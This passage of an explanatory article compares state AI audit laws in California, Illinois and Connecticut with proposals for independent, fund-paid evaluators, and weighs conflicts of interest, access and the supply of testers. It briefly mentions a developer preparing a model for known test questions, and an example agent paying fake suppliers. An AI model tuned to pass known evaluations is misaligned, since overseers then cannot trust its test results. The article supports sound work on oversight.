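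Illinois's new AI law offers narrower protection, to whistleblowers who work for developers. It also lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, so a researcher's finding that an agent pays fake suppliers would not normally qualify.

### What three states expect of a tester

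California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), the law takes effect on January 1 and creates a voluntary system. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses.

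The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and the state doesn't endorse any product that passes. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the new standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029.

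Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary of SB 315 by the law firm DLA Piper. The governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers of advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year. The state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this requirement to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

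The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Senate's text doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free use of a developer's models would count. As in California, the developer may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

This rule prevents only the crudest kind of influence. The E-Settle advisers who received a fixed fee were about as biased in private as those who shared in their clients' gains. An auditor that could lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report also has a reason to write a favorable one, even without a bonus.

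Illinois gives auditors much better access. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes that plan itself, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. The Senate's text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a developer advertises that it passed its Illinois audit, the wholesaler therefore learns nothing about double payments.

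The developer also controls most of what outsiders see. It publishes a summary and a copy of the audit report, with redactions where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, so an official who suspects excessive redactions may be unable to check. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

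The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary trial program, for which the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five verifiers. The relevant section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the program ends on March 31, 2031. A verified company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or property damage, but not in a case brought by the state. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

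Under the act, each applicant to become a verifier proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the application. If the department isn't strict, verifiers could compete for customers by proposing easy standards. This gives verifiers a larger role than Fathom describes. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach and takes no corporate donations, says that the state will set safety goals and independent experts will check whether products meet them.

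The act also gives verifiers a reason to be careful. The state can drop a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to Guerrero's idea of giving experts a stake in being right. The penalty depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the model.

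The table compares the three laws with two proposals for stricter systems.

| Law or proposal | Who appoints the tester | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who publishes the findings | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed; criteria due by 2028) | Any company that wants an assessment | The assessed company may pay | None | Not specified | State can suspend or end a verifier's designation |
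| Illinois SB 315 (signed; audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Developer, after redactions | State receives only the redacted report |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted; starts October 2027) | A volunteering company, from up to five approved verifiers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; verifiers report to the state each year | State can withdraw a verifier's approval |
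| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Developer, under standard terms that prevent shopping for a friendly auditor | Developer for now, with an urgent search for alternatives | Deep access that increases with the level of assurance | Auditor and developer, in summary or redacted form | A separate body that oversees auditors |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | A committee that companies don't control | Companies, through a compulsory fund | What the tester needs, with an arbitrator for disputes | A required public statement, with full findings for the overseer | Overseer reviews some of the work; a reserve pays for repeat tests |

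None of the three laws pays anyone to repeat an auditor's measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Congress, Brussels and the testers' own standard

A compulsory federal system is still only a proposal. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by testers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a bill in October.

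They also describe the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June under which a federal center for AI standards would license the testers. The draft would protect testers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This might persuade more people to do the work, since a small testing group could hardly survive a lawsuit over a major accident. But it would also protect a tester that sincerely explained away a fault, and the experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that such bias is common.

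*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that call for outside evaluation. The European Commission published the code in 2025, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act itself may be more useful to a firm that builds an invoice agent on another company's model. Kalkar and colleagues point to an article that requires model providers to share technical information with such firms but protects trade secrets.

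Testers have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, the tester needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The tester must at least be able to ask the model anything, and ideally can examine the model's internals. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

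AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so a tester could meet every condition this year and still worry that it won't be invited back next year if its report is harsh.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for advanced AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do a level three or four audit.

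With a label such as "level one," the wholesaler would know that a favorable report relies on the developer's honesty. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could get more business from such audits. This is a reason to scrutinize their case for more auditing, but it hardly affects the case for labeling audits.

Without waiting for any of this, a buyer can ask for something simpler, the short statement that *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes for each evaluation. It would list who did the evaluation, what it covered, what methods the tester used, what access the tester had, how the tester protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work.

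### Taking the choice away from the developer

A pass from even a competent, honest auditor is less informative when a company can choose among auditors. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Suppose every auditor passes all good agents and 20% of bad ones. A pass from a randomly chosen auditor then has a likelihood ratio of 5. But if the auditors' mistakes are independent, and the developer of a bad agent can quietly try three auditors and publish the first pass, the developer has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting one, and the ratio falls to about 2.

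Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Their system would work as follows:

1. Companies pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. The fee depends on the size of the company and how much work the evaluation needs.
2. Qualified testers submit plans that say what they would test, how, and what access they would need.
3. A committee on which neither companies nor testers have a vote first rejects inadequate plans and then compares the costs of the rest. Where several testers qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
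4. The company can object to a tester that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays as the tester completes agreed stages of the work. A favorable result earns nothing extra, and neither does finding more failures.

A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original tester could block. The body that licenses testers would also review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. The plan therefore resembles the Gujarat reform but has no bonus for accuracy.

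One of its smaller rules, which could matter a great deal, is that a tester should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as its finding when it doesn't get the records it needs. In the earlier example of an evaluator that spotted 90% of serious problems, withheld records cut the likelihood ratio of its approval from 10 to 2.7. If the evaluator had reported insufficient evidence whenever records were missing, the ratio would have been about 14, because a bad agent would have got approval only 7% of the time. This assumes that developers of good agents hand over their records, which the rule would give them a strong reason to do.

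The Tech Policy Press article also proposes that the leading AI companies contribute to a common fund. Whether companies can stop paying matters more than where the money comes from. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. By contrast, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American financial auditors, collects fees that companies must pay by law.

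A common fund would make testers dependent on its committee. A tester that annoys one developer today can look for another client, but one that annoyed the committee could lose most of its work. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for committee members, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a yearly public audit of the fund. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet.

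### Scarce testers, secrets and cost

There may not be enough qualified people to do this testing. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. Some safeguards would make it smaller. For example, Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing jobs, which would keep out some of those who know the models best.

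The shortage of testers looks manageable for the largest developers. METR's November study of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. If six developers each needed two such studies a year, six or seven full-time people could do them. Each study would cover only one question, so broad audits would need several times as many people. The shortage is a bigger problem for ordinary uses of AI. If 10,000 firms like the wholesaler each wanted one week of a tester's time, they would need about 200 testers working all year.

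Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require outside evaluation only where the possible harm justifies it. A company might need an outside evaluation if it uses a model to screen job applicants, but not if it uses the same model to draft emails. This would also limit the cost, which is much harder for small developers to bear than for large ones. The wholesaler's agent would probably be exempt unless a wrong payment could do serious damage.

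Wider access also creates security risks, since each person who can see a model's internals could leak them or be targeted by thieves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says these risks make many developers hesitate to grant deep access. It adds that testers need privacy too. A developer that could watch a tester's work might learn the questions in advance and prepare the model for them.

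The Illinois law allows secure rooms on the developer's premises, which protect the developer's secrets but could make it easier for the developer to watch the tester. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarize it. With a summary, the auditor would also have to trust the system that wrote it. Many tests, such as counting an invoice agent's errors, don't require access to those secrets.

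Testers who take no money from developers could also come to share their outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worry that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles and hold similar ideas about which risks matter. Anthropic has suggested a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an AI-enabled disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law uses almost the same figures. These are serious risks, but a testing profession built around them would have little practice finding the faults that most buyers face.

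The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading AI developers founded, argues for a more flexible approach. It says that outside assessments "in appropriate contexts" can confirm safety claims, bring in expertise and complement developers' internal work. It wants the science and tools of evaluation to advance alongside longer-term standards. If a law fixed the testing method now, testers might have to keep using it after researchers found a better one. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders would take a long time to discover.

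These are good reasons for developers to run many of the tests and to help outsiders set up theirs, but not for a developer to choose who checks its claims or which findings the public can read. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI got its objection heard without controlling the test.
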